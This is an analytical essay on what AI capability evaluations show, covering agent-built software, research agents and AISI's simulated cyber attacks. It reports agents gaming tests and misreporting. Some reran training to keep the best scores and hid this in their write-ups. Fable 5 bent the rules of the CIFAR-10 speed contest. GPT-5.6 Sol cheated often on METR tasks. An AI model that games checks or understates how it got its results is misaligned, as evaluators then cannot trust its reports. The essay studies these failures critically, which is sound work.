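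The agents wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust code. Their compiler could build a working version of Linux for three families of processor, passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, and compiled the video game Doom. Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same project. The first Opus 4 models barely produced a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real-world project.

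Those comparisons hold the task fixed and change the model, the reverse of the check in this section. They are good evidence that the models improved at this project, but not of how the same approach would do on a database or a spreadsheet program. Each round also gave Carlini another chance to learn what this project needed.

### The tests around the agents

Carlini writes that he put most of his effort into the agents' environment, particularly the tests. An agent left alone will try to pass whatever tests it is given, so he thought the tests had to be nearly perfect. He collected high-quality test suites for compilers, wrote scripts to build existing open-source programs, watched for mistakes and added tests to catch them. Late in the project, when new features kept breaking old ones, he set up stricter checks on every change.

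He also had to rescue the agents when they reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Until then, each agent could take a different failing test. But the kernel is one enormous program, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini got round this with GCC, a mature C compiler that people have developed over decades:

1. GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler handled the rest.
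2. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the new compiler's share of the files.
3. If it failed, GCC took over some of those files too, which narrowed down where the fault was.
4. Some files worked separately but failed together, so a further search looked for faulty pairs.

Different agents could now look for different faults. The agents wrote the fixes themselves, but a person had noticed why they were stuck and found a way to divide up the work.

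By the standards of the previous section, this is help that someone wrote after watching the system fail the same test. But comparing a new program with a trusted one is a general technique that would be just as useful for many other projects. The main restriction is that a trusted program has to exist. Anyone writing the first compiler for a new language would have no equivalent of GCC and probably no large collection of tests. The $20,000 covers only the last part of a much longer effort, since it leaves out Carlini's time and all the work that went into GCC and the test suites.

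It is less clear how much the instructions helped. Jones (2026), in *An LLM generated C compiler*, points out that Anthropic released the compiler but not the prompts, and suspects that they contained a lot of detailed advice from someone who knows compilers well. Carlini says that he specified some aspects of the design, such as how the compiler should represent a program while optimising it, but gave no detail on how to build them. Publishing the prompts would largely settle the question. The answer matters because a method that needs a compiler expert to write the instructions would need a database expert if the next project were a database.

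### What the reviewers found

Carlini lists several failures himself. Linux starts on ordinary PC processors in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage has to fit in 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version took more than 60 kilobytes, so the compiler calls GCC for this part. The agents had also begun writing an assembler and a linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, but these were still buggy, and the demonstration used GCC's. The compiled programs ran less efficiently than programs compiled by GCC with all its optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs often broke something else.

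An accurate narrow claim therefore has to include both uses of GCC, as a guide during development and as part of the finished product, at least on PC processors.

Chris Lattner, who built Clang, one of the main alternatives to GCC, reviewed the code and its history in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He called it a competent textbook implementation, of the kind a strong team of undergraduates might produce early in a project. He was impressed that the agents kept a consistent structure across so many connected parts. But he saw nothing new in the design, and thought several choices looked like attempts to pass the tests instead of solving the general problem. He expected the compiler to do badly on programs outside its test suite, and thought the bugs users had reported confirmed this.

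Jones tried some small programs and found that the compiler handled correct C well. It was very poor at detecting programs that follow the grammar of C but make no sense, and at least one of its optimisations had been coded but did nothing. Jones thinks the first problem arose because most published C code contains no such errors. The tests may also have contributed, since a project that mainly rewards compiling working programs gives agents little reason to learn to reject broken ones.

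Lattner's criticism is about whether the *compiler* works on new programs, not whether the *method* works on new projects. The two are connected, though, because if agents build little beyond what the tests check, the result on any project will be about as good as its tests. The method might still be general, but the engineering claim would have to be that, given thorough tests, it produces software that passes them.

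The long list of real programs that the compiler can build is some evidence against the harshest reading of Lattner's review. But Carlini had set agents to work on several of them, including the databases SQLite and Redis, so the compiler had been developed using those programs. A fairer test would have used a few large programs that no agent had tried to compile. Users ran a similar test after the release and found the trouble with "hello world".

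Claude's memory of existing compilers also helped. Lattner says that GCC and LLVM, the larger project to which Clang belongs, were clearly in the model's training data, and that Claude in effect translated large parts of them into Rust. He doesn't object to this, since he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang. But it limits what else the method could be expected to build, because few kinds of software have public code as good, or textbooks as detailed, as compilers do.

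### A browser and a web framework

The famous projects should not be counted together as repeated tests of one method. A month before the compiler, Wilson Lin at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, used hundreds of agents running on GPT-5.2 to build a web browser. The agents worked without interruption for a week and wrote over a million lines of code, including their own engine for drawing web pages. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for ordinary use, and users who built the browser in the standard way complained that its welcome page froze.

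In both the browser and compiler projects, agents worked productively for days on a single program, but the product disappointed people who tried to use it. Lin and Carlini used models from different companies, and Lin arranged his agents in a hierarchy, while Carlini's had no leader. Even if both projects had succeeded completely, they would have shown only that two methods each worked once. The projects make it more likely that some general approach works, but they don't show that either method does.

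The Next.js rebuild had a different problem, its reliance on earlier human work. Next.js already had tests that described what the new version should do, and Vite, an existing tool for building websites, did part of the job. The reported $1,100 excludes the cost of this earlier work, so a team building a framework without such a predecessor would also have to pay for the tests.

Kapoor and colleagues also mention persistent security problems in the new version. This is not surprising, because tests usually check that a feature works when used as intended. A program can pass every ordinary test and still be vulnerable to attackers who use it in ways nobody intended.

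### Twenty-five programs, one scaffold

A better check would give one scaffold many programs to build under the same rules, with no one fixing the tests partway through. *MirrorCode* does this. Epoch AI developed the benchmark with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and released it in June 2026. Its 25 programs include Unix tools, interpreters for programming languages, and software for compression, cryptography and biology.

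In each task, an agent has to rebuild one of these programs without seeing its source code. The agent gets the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program any number of times on any input. Epoch AI uses the same simple scaffold for every task. The agent can edit files, run commands and check its work against the example tests, but it has no internet access. The scaffold summarises the agent's history when it grows too long.

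Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, 34% of them are held out, so the agent never sees them while it works. To pass a test, the new program has to produce exactly the same text as the original, including any error messages. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the new program passes every test.

| | C compiler | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1 | 25 |
| Trusted program to compare with | GCC | The original program |
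| Changes to the setup during the work | Carlini added tests as faults appeared | None |
| Tests the agents never saw | None reported | 34% on average |
| Standard for success | No single pass mark | Every test passed |

The held-out tests address the weakness that Lattner found in the compiler. An agent that could see every test could store the answers in a table instead of writing the program. Epoch AI also scores the finished code in a separate environment without the original program, so the new version can't call it. When the researchers told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

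Held-out tests can still miss rare faults. The software package gotree, for example, has 2,001 tests. Suppose 34% of them, about 680, were held out, and that these were a random sample of what users do. They would have only a 0.1% chance of missing a fault that affected one use in a hundred, but about a 50% chance of missing one that affected one use in a thousand. Such testing is good enough for most purposes, though perhaps not for cryptography, where an attacker may be looking for a single unusual input.

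Gotree, a program biologists use to work with evolutionary trees, is also Epoch AI's main example of what agents can do. It has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that a human engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that makes the agent between 6 and 50 times as fast. The range is wide mainly because the human time was estimated rather than measured.

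Strictly speaking, the agent failed, because its best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and went wrong on an unusual case in a command for editing dates. Epoch AI describes the task as solved in its main text and corrects this in a footnote. A biologist would hardly notice the difference, so the strict rule probably counts some very useful software as failures. But the rule has an advantage over a threshold such as 99%, which the C compiler reached on most of its test suites while still failing on programs that people cared about.

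### How much the agents may have remembered

All the programs in MirrorCode have open-source originals, so models have probably seen the code in training. Epoch AI therefore screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs, and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, but it can't rule out that memorisation helped.

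This is reasonable evidence, though difficulty could confound it. Models are most likely to have memorised famous programs, which may also tend to be bigger and harder to rebuild. Memory could then help a great deal with every program the model had memorised and still not be enough for the hardest ones. Comparing memorised and unmemorised programs of about the same size would be more informative.

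Three of the 25 programs are private, which makes it harder for developers to prepare for them specifically. Epoch AI expects the abilities that MirrorCode measures to carry over to programs no model has seen. That seems likely to be at least partly right, but it is a prediction. A direct test would be to commission a few new programs of similar size and keep them off the internet until agents had tried to rebuild them.

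### Reading the solve rate

When MirrorCode came out, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, at 56%, and The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* ranked GPT-5.5 second. For an engineering claim, that solve rate is more useful than the compiler, the browser and Next.js together, because it includes the failures.

The 56% figure still comes from a small sample. Even if the 25 programs were a random selection of all similar software, it would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 76%. Running each task more times would not narrow that range much, since the main uncertainty is about programs that are not in the benchmark.

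The result also depends on the budget. Epoch AI notes that many programming benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. A single run of one of the largest tasks in MirrorCode cost $2,600, and the agent worked for 19 days with no human help. Under a $10 limit, evaluators would have learned almost nothing from that task about what the model could do.

Epoch AI has since changed the rules for its public leaderboard, where it still describes the benchmark as not fully solved. The leaderboard leaves out the smallest programs and uses the other 15, each in two programming languages. One is usually Go, which is popular, and the other is Ada, for which models have far less code to learn from. Agents get three attempts at each task, of up to seven days each, so the 19-day run would now exceed the limit. Epoch AI warns that these scores are not directly comparable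 with those in the original paper, so measuring progress since June requires comparing models under one set of rules.

Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), a similar test of newer models, measures whether they can rewrite working programs in another language. At the end of October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 69.83%, and models from Google and OpenAI scored within about two points. Three companies, presumably with rather different training data, have evidently all produced models that can do much of this work.

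High scores will become harder to interpret as developers train models on similar tasks. *ProgramGym* (2026) describes environments for training agents to reproduce whole programs, the kind of task used in MirrorCode. Such training would give a model a real skill, but it could also make MirrorCode a worse guide to the model's ability in the rest of software engineering, as with the pelican drawings.

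### What depends on exact checking

MirrorCode suggests that much of what impressed people about the compiler also applies to other kinds of programs. Agents can plan the structure of a large program and keep improving it over days of work, in several areas of computing, with a scaffold that nobody adapted to the task. They also don't need a test suite as good as the one Carlini assembled, because an agent with access to the original program can make its own tests by trying inputs and recording the outputs.

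MirrorCode's tasks still require an original program to copy. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's newsletter objects that this makes the tasks ideal for language models. The reader argues that the programs are mostly collections of standard functions with many published examples, and that an agent can build these functions one at a time, checking each against the original.

The objection is partly right. Carlini's agents made steady progress while they had hundreds of separate tests to work through, but got stuck on the kernel, which was one big problem. But people also build software by dividing it into small parts, and deciding how to divide it is a large part of the skill. Since MirrorCode hides the source code, agents have to decide this for themselves. The objection is a good reason to limit the engineering claim to software whose correct behaviour an agent can look up, but not to dismiss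 the results.

Plenty of valuable work falls within that limit, such as moving an old program to a modern language, but much ordinary programming falls outside it. When a customer asks for a new feature, there is no finished version to compare with, and part of the job is working out what the customer wants. Matching the original's output also doesn't show whether another programmer could understand the code and safely change it.

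*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tries to measure some of these other qualities. It comes from Cognition, which sells a programming agent called Devin. Experienced maintainers of open-source projects write the criteria for judging whether they would accept a change. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, the highest of the models compared, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. These are weighted scores on a list of criteria, so they can't be compared directly with MirrorCode's solve rate.

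The drop from Cognition's previous version is more revealing. On that version, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and a model called SWE-2 scored 50.0%. On the new version, which has larger tasks and stricter standards, Claude's score fell by about 9 points and SWE-2's by about 26. The two models scored similarly on one benchmark but not on the other, even though both benchmarks test programming and come from the same company.

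Work outside programming can be even harder to check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on tasks from its everyday work.

To test more directly how far agents rely on exact checking, an evaluator could give them only the documentation for the programs in MirrorCode, with no original to run and no example tests, and score the results in the usual way. A small fall in the solve rate would suggest that agents can build software from a description, which is much closer to what most programmers do. A large fall would suggest that they had mainly been correcting their mistakes against the original. Before attributing a large fall to the agents, the evaluator should have a few engineers try the same tasks, because some of the documentation may be too vague for anyone to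 follow.

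## Tests built on unpublished research

The agents in MirrorCode could check every guess against a finished program. Researchers rarely have anything like that, which makes research awkward to use as a test. An agent may have read the answer to a question if it is already published, but if nobody has studied the question, nobody is well placed to judge the agent's work.

A finished paper that is not yet public avoids both problems. Its findings are not in any model's training data or on the web, so an agent can't recall them or look them up. Its authors have also spent months on the question and can tell a sensible approach from a poor one.

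Most tests of AI research ability instead give the agent a number to improve, such as the time it takes to train a network. A program can score these tasks, but they leave out much of what researchers do, including choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question and recognising that an idea has failed. Some developers have sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. Kirgis and colleagues consider conference reviewing too inconsistent for this purpose. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

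### How a shadow evaluation works

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a *shadow evaluation*, because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their paper. They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. The original researchers wrote down a central question from each paper, without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set a budget large enough to answer it.

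One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they rely on. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell but not when changes in the data were harmless, and to explain why the alarm worked particularly well for this kind of model.

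Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, the scaffold from the App Store experiment. It had $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for renting GPUs (the processors used to train AI), full access to the web, and six days, including an extension. It could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and reviewed it as a conference referee would. At the end, the original authors graded the papers as if reviewing for a top conference.

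### Sound engineering, rejected papers

The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced typeset papers. The only technical problem they could not fix themselves was a bug in OpenClaw. Nine of the eleven collaborators had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got 2 and the alarm paper got 1.

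In the alarm paper, the agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that none beat simpler methods, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, confirmed from experience that the signals the agent tried don't work, but called the generalization a "proof by example" fallacy.

David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, objected to how the agent had measured personality. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. A model that had picked up only the vocabulary would seem to have changed its personality. A program that graded the work by that word count would have rewarded the agent for this mistake.

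The papers had some value. Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, and Africa was interested in one result. Earlier research had found that training a model on harmful answers to a narrow set of questions can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training on the style of such answers alone did not have this effect.

### Why the agents failed

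The team spent over a hundred hours reading the logs, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the experiment. Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures:

1. The agents misjudged what publishable research requires. They rejected promising hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.
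2. They did not respond creatively to criticism. When a reviewer found a basic flaw, they added caveats or narrowed the claim instead of designing a better experiment.
3. They did not abandon failing approaches. The alarm agent had ruled out six ideas within 14 hours and never fundamentally changed course in the days that remained.
4. They managed their resources badly. Both spent less than half of their model budget, and one declared the project complete seven hours before a deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
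5. They stopped following instructions. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

These failures overlap, since an agent that gives up on its best ideas early will also have money left over. The rules may also have pushed the alarm agent towards presenting its failure as a discovery, because each agent had to hand in a paper and could not report that it had failed.

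The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The system seemed able to recognise poor research but not to improve it, roughly the reverse of o1-ioi, which could write good programs but often failed to pick them out. Kirgis and colleagues point out, though, that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. An evaluator could check this by giving the agents' reviewer the original authors' papers as well.

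### A different model and scaffold

To see whether OpenClaw was the cause, Kirgis and colleagues gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Whenever the agent stopped with time and money left, the scaffold had another copy of the model review the draft and then sent the agent back to work.

That fixed the unspent budget, but the agent spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. It found a real dataset whose contents had shifted naturally, which was better than the artificial shifts the earlier agent had mostly used. But its experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new.

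The second run makes it less likely that a faulty scaffold was the cause, but a better scaffold might still help. Opus 4.8 wrote noticeably worse papers in pilot runs with reasoning switched off, so elicitation clearly made some difference. The evaluators also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold using logs from the pilots, but it made sweeping changes based on single examples and did not fix the main problems.

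### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval also uses research that the models have not seen, but it scores the result numerically. In the test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents had to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself using its previous mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

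On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar training time and excluded gains that broke the rules, Sol's share fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's share was 2% in the full report (Owen, 2026), which Owen and Bye treat as no real improvement.

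Both agents inflated their reported results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above the mean, even if the method does nothing. The transcripts show that both agents understood this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out.

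SDPO is a success that people chose to publish, and many human ideas fail, so a typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have reached 15% either. Without a human control group, the test shows only that the models fell well short of one good paper. Kirgis and colleagues say they did not use Fable 5 for their main runs because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits affected Epoch AI's test, the 2% score understates what the underlying model could do.

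### Newer models that knew the method

Before Epoch AI had finished its write-up, developers released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. The model's own write-up did not mention the method, but it had searched the code it was given for "SDPO". Most of the apparent progress in inventing methods was probably memory, and anyone who saw only the scores would have missed this.

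The contaminated runs still tested whether a model that already knew the idea could make it work, and the newer models could not fully do that either. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. When Epoch AI gave the original Fable 5 the text of the paper, that model also fell short of the human result.

This qualifies the finding that agents can already do the engineering. The agents in the shadow evaluations could set up experiments and keep them running for days. Matching the inventors' results with a difficult new method requires more, such as working out whether a poor result comes from a wrong idea or faulty code.

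### The CIFAR-10 speed record

Agents do much better on research tasks with a precise target. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs for training and testing image classifiers. In one long-running contest, entrants try to train a network to 94% accuracy on it as fast as possible, using a single GPU. In 2026, evaluators gave Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five runs each, without internet access, to beat the record of 1.98 seconds.

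Fable 5 cut the time to 1.83 seconds, a 7.6% improvement. It first trained the network on shrunken images, which take less computation, then moved to full-sized ones. People had long used this trick on larger image collections, but it was new to the CIFAR-10 record. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record. Both considered the same trick but never tried it, and in one run Opus dismissed it on the mistaken grounds that an existing solution already used it.

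The timing software had measured a gain of about 22% for Fable 5, because the model had also found ways to bend the rules. It prepared data before the clock started. It resubmitted equivalent programs to try to get a faster machine, and in its best run it waited an untimed minute to let the GPU cool down. It seems to have treated preparing the data early as fair, but it used the word "genuine" only for other improvements. The evaluators had to remove these changes and run the program 200 times to find the real gain.

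Models also exploit flaws in other automatically scored tests. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with its standard scaffold. The model's score depended so heavily on how METR treated attempts to cheat that it was hard to tell how capable the model was.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming of this kind in their logs, and their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. This may be because the agents had no simple score to inflate, but two main runs with one model aren't enough to establish that.

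### A similar contest with stricter rules

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger experiment on nanoGPT, a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Eighteen models made 153 runs in total, without internet access. After earlier agents abused the rules, the company required every record attempt to include eight training runs with fixed random settings that the agent could not change. The average had to beat the target by a margin that luck would produce about once in a thousand tries. An automatic monitor then found no cheating in hundreds of reports.

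The baseline was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap, while GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%. No run produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found similar ideas, but the better ones tested them more carefully. They repeated borderline experiments and went back to ideas that had failed, while weaker models often dropped an idea after one bad run. The agents in the shadow evaluations made the same mistake, so part of what Kirgis and colleagues call poor judgement also matters when the goal is precise.

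### From parts of the job to the whole job

An agent that can't run experiments can't complete an empirical research project, so failing at the engineering would predict failing at the whole job. Success at the engineering predicts much less, because the agent could still fail for other reasons, such as choosing a poor measure or refusing to abandon a bad idea.

Scores on well-defined research tasks can't fill this gap reliably. Fable 5 did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on nanoGPT but worse on Epoch AI's test of invention. The comparison isn't clean, because the scaffolds and budgets differed and Fable 5's limits may have affected the result. But anyone using the nanoGPT results to predict which model would invent the better training method would have picked the wrong one.

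How much the missing skills matter depends on what the agent is for. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If running experiments takes up half of a research project and agents do that part a hundred times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505 of its original time. It finishes just under twice as fast, because people still do the other half at their old pace. That would greatly help a laboratory that kept its researchers, but it wouldn't let a laboratory replace them.

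Agents might also advance AI a long way by improving measurable targets alone. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. By August 2026, there was little public evidence that agents were having this effect. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined progress on seven optimisation problems, including CIFAR-10 and nanoGPT. AI had contributed to the records in those two contests, but progress had not clearly accelerated in either. Companies may have made faster progress without publishing it.

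### Whether the graders were fair

The reviewers in the shadow evaluations knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. There are signs that this affected their view. In a comment he did not intend for the formal review, Africa complained that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". An agent could miss that point and still do good research. Stephan Rabanser was on the team that ran the experiment and had also co-written the original alarm paper.

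This bias probably made the grades harsher, but it is unlikely to explain the rejections. Anyone can check that the papers were too long, and the claim that no signal could work doesn't follow from a few failures. The agents' own reviewer had no rival paper to defend and still mostly recommended a weak rejection. Outside experts can't yet judge the alarm agent's paper, because Kirgis and colleagues withheld it and its detailed logs while the original study was not public.

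A stronger design would give some human researchers the same question, budget and six-day limit. The original authors could then grade the human and AI papers without knowing which was which. Blind grading would reduce the bias, and the human papers would show how much people could achieve in six days, since the original authors spent far longer on their papers. This design would be expensive, and the graders might still recognize the agents' writing.

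### Two papers

Two rejections alone are very weak evidence, because even an agent that usually succeeded could fail twice in a row. The experiment is more persuasive than this count because the logs show similar mistakes on two unrelated questions, and again when one of those questions was given to a different model and scaffold.

Both questions came from empirical AI research and required original ideas. Agents might do better on work that extends an existing method in an obvious direction, which makes up much of ordinary research, and worse on projects that require months of data collection. The results therefore count against the claim that these agents could take over open-ended AI research, but they don't show what share of research projects the agents could complete.

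### Questions that expire

A shadow evaluation stops working as a test of new models once its answer is public. The personality paper has been published, so any model trained on recent data may know its findings, which can distort its score, as the case of GPT-6 Astra shows. An older model can still be tested fairly if it has no web access.

*ResearchGym* (2026) uses recent published papers instead of unpublished work, and withholds their methods. Agents try to develop better methods, and a program scores the results. Such a test is much easier to repeat, but it works only for models that have not learned the withheld methods in training.

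Kirgis and colleagues can replace expired questions because researchers are always writing new papers, but results on different questions are hard to compare. If a model passes a new question next year, the model may be more capable or the question may be easier. Evaluators could help tell which by also giving the question to an older model, with the same scaffold and budget. If Opus 4.8 still failed and the new model passed, an easier question would be a much less likely explanation for the improvement.

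Kirgis and colleagues planned further shadow evaluations with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but newer models have since overtaken all three. The closest evidence on the latest systems is Hong's test of everyday work at Epoch AI. The models that fell short there included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Everyday work at Epoch AI differs from writing a conference paper, so it is still unclear whether either model could pass a shadow evaluation.

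## What passes and failures justify in safety decisions

Developers and governments often have to decide what to do about a new model before they know how well its test results reflect its general ability. They worry most about dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or automating AI research faster than people can oversee it. Evaluators can't let a model attack a real company to see how much damage it does, so they build a few hard tasks meant to require the same abilities.

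Evaluators also have little time. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days before its release, using five tasks to help judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. One was a constrained version of the nanoGPT contest, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not try to check whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies.

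### The unequal weight of passes and failures

A pass shows that the model has an ability under the conditions of the test, even if many other attempts failed. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked a tool, a good prompt or a large enough budget. A failure is good evidence that a dangerous ability is absent only if the testers made a strong effort to elicit it and the task was no harder than what the model would have to do to cause real harm.

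Suppose someone wants to know whether a burglar could break into ordinary houses. If he can open a bank vault, that is a strong sign that he could. If he tries his best and can't open a garden shed, the houses are probably safe. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, failing to open the vault and succeeding in opening the shed are both weak evidence, because a harmless burglar is about as likely as a dangerous one to do either.

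Easy tasks are therefore better for ruling out a danger, and hard ones for confirming it. A single task could do both only if it closely matched the dangerous activity, but most test tasks are harder than the real activity in some ways and easier in others.

### A simulated attack on a corporate network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the cybersecurity skills of AI models since 2023. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that this history let AISI compare Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview like for like with earlier systems.

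Many of AISI's tests are short challenges in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at the expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025. But AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that even these challenges test skills in isolation, while a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours.

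In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so its seven failed runs must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Counting steps gave AISI some warning that a pass might be coming, which recording only failures would not have done.

Small improvements in reliability also matter in a long chain. If every step were equally hard and one mistake ended the run, a model that succeeded at about 96% of steps would finish 30% of its runs, and one that succeeded at about 98% would finish 60%. These figures are a rough illustration, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often try again.

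Other passes soon followed. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the simulation in two of ten attempts. AISI published further results in May, including some for a second simulation, Cooling Tower.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | Not reported |
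| Newer version of Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Three passes in ten are compatible with a success rate from about 9% to 61%, allowing a 5% risk of error at each end. The results are much better evidence that these models can complete the attack than of how often they would do so or which model is better at it.

### What the simulation left out

AISI warns that its simulated networks are easier targets than many real ones. They had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that companies often use. The model also faced no penalty for actions that would have set off security alerts.

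These omissions affect how to interpret the success rate. In the simulation, a failed attempt used up only computing time, so a model that succeeded 30% of the time could try again. In a company that monitors its network, the first failure might alert the staff and make later attempts much harder.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could, on its own, attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable business networks once someone had gained access to them. AISI was not sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. It had told the model to attack and given it network access, so the result doesn't show that the model would attack anyone unprompted.

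AISI makes a limited transfer claim, extending the result from one simulated network only to real networks with similarly poor defences. Even that step involves some judgement, since ten runs on one network can't show how much the result depends on that network's particular weaknesses.

The result matters even though the simulation had no defenders, because many organisations have weak security and an attacker can look for an easy target. The simulation may be fairly close to the danger those organisations face, but it is a poor match for an attack on a well-defended bank.

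### A failure that lasted about a month

Cooling Tower simulates an attack involving operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. When Mythos Preview failed it in April, AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking operational technology. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the simulation, so the evaluators learned little about how it would handle the rest.

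The token budget was another reason for caution. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview made more progress with larger budgets up to that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more. A failure at 100 million tokens is therefore weak evidence that an attacker using several times as many would also fail.

By May a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. AISI observed that notable jumps in ability don't always require a new model release. The rise from 3 to 6 completed runs on The Last Ones could easily be luck. If both versions had the same success rate, and they completed nine of the twenty runs between them, the newer one would get at least six of those nine about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower results make a real improvement more likely, because no model had completed that simulation before.

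A reassuring failure can also go out of date quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimates of how fast models' cyber time horizons are growing. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold in a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time at 80% reliability was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than the faster trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a new trend. Either way, a safety decision based on a model's failures needs a date for repeating the tests.

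### When the tests become too easy

Evaluators can rule out a danger most convincingly when a model fails at an easier task that the danger requires. As models improve and pass these easier tasks, evaluators lose that argument, but the passes don't prove that the danger is real. A developer who says it can't rule out an ability may be in this position. That is a weaker claim than saying the model has the ability, though readers may easily confuse the two.

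Help Net Security reports near-100% results on cyber tests for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and says the latest models are starting to exceed the limits of AISI's testing framework. AISI expects that simulations without defences will stop distinguishing between the most capable models. It plans to build better-defended networks, with active monitoring and people or systems that respond to attacks as they happen.

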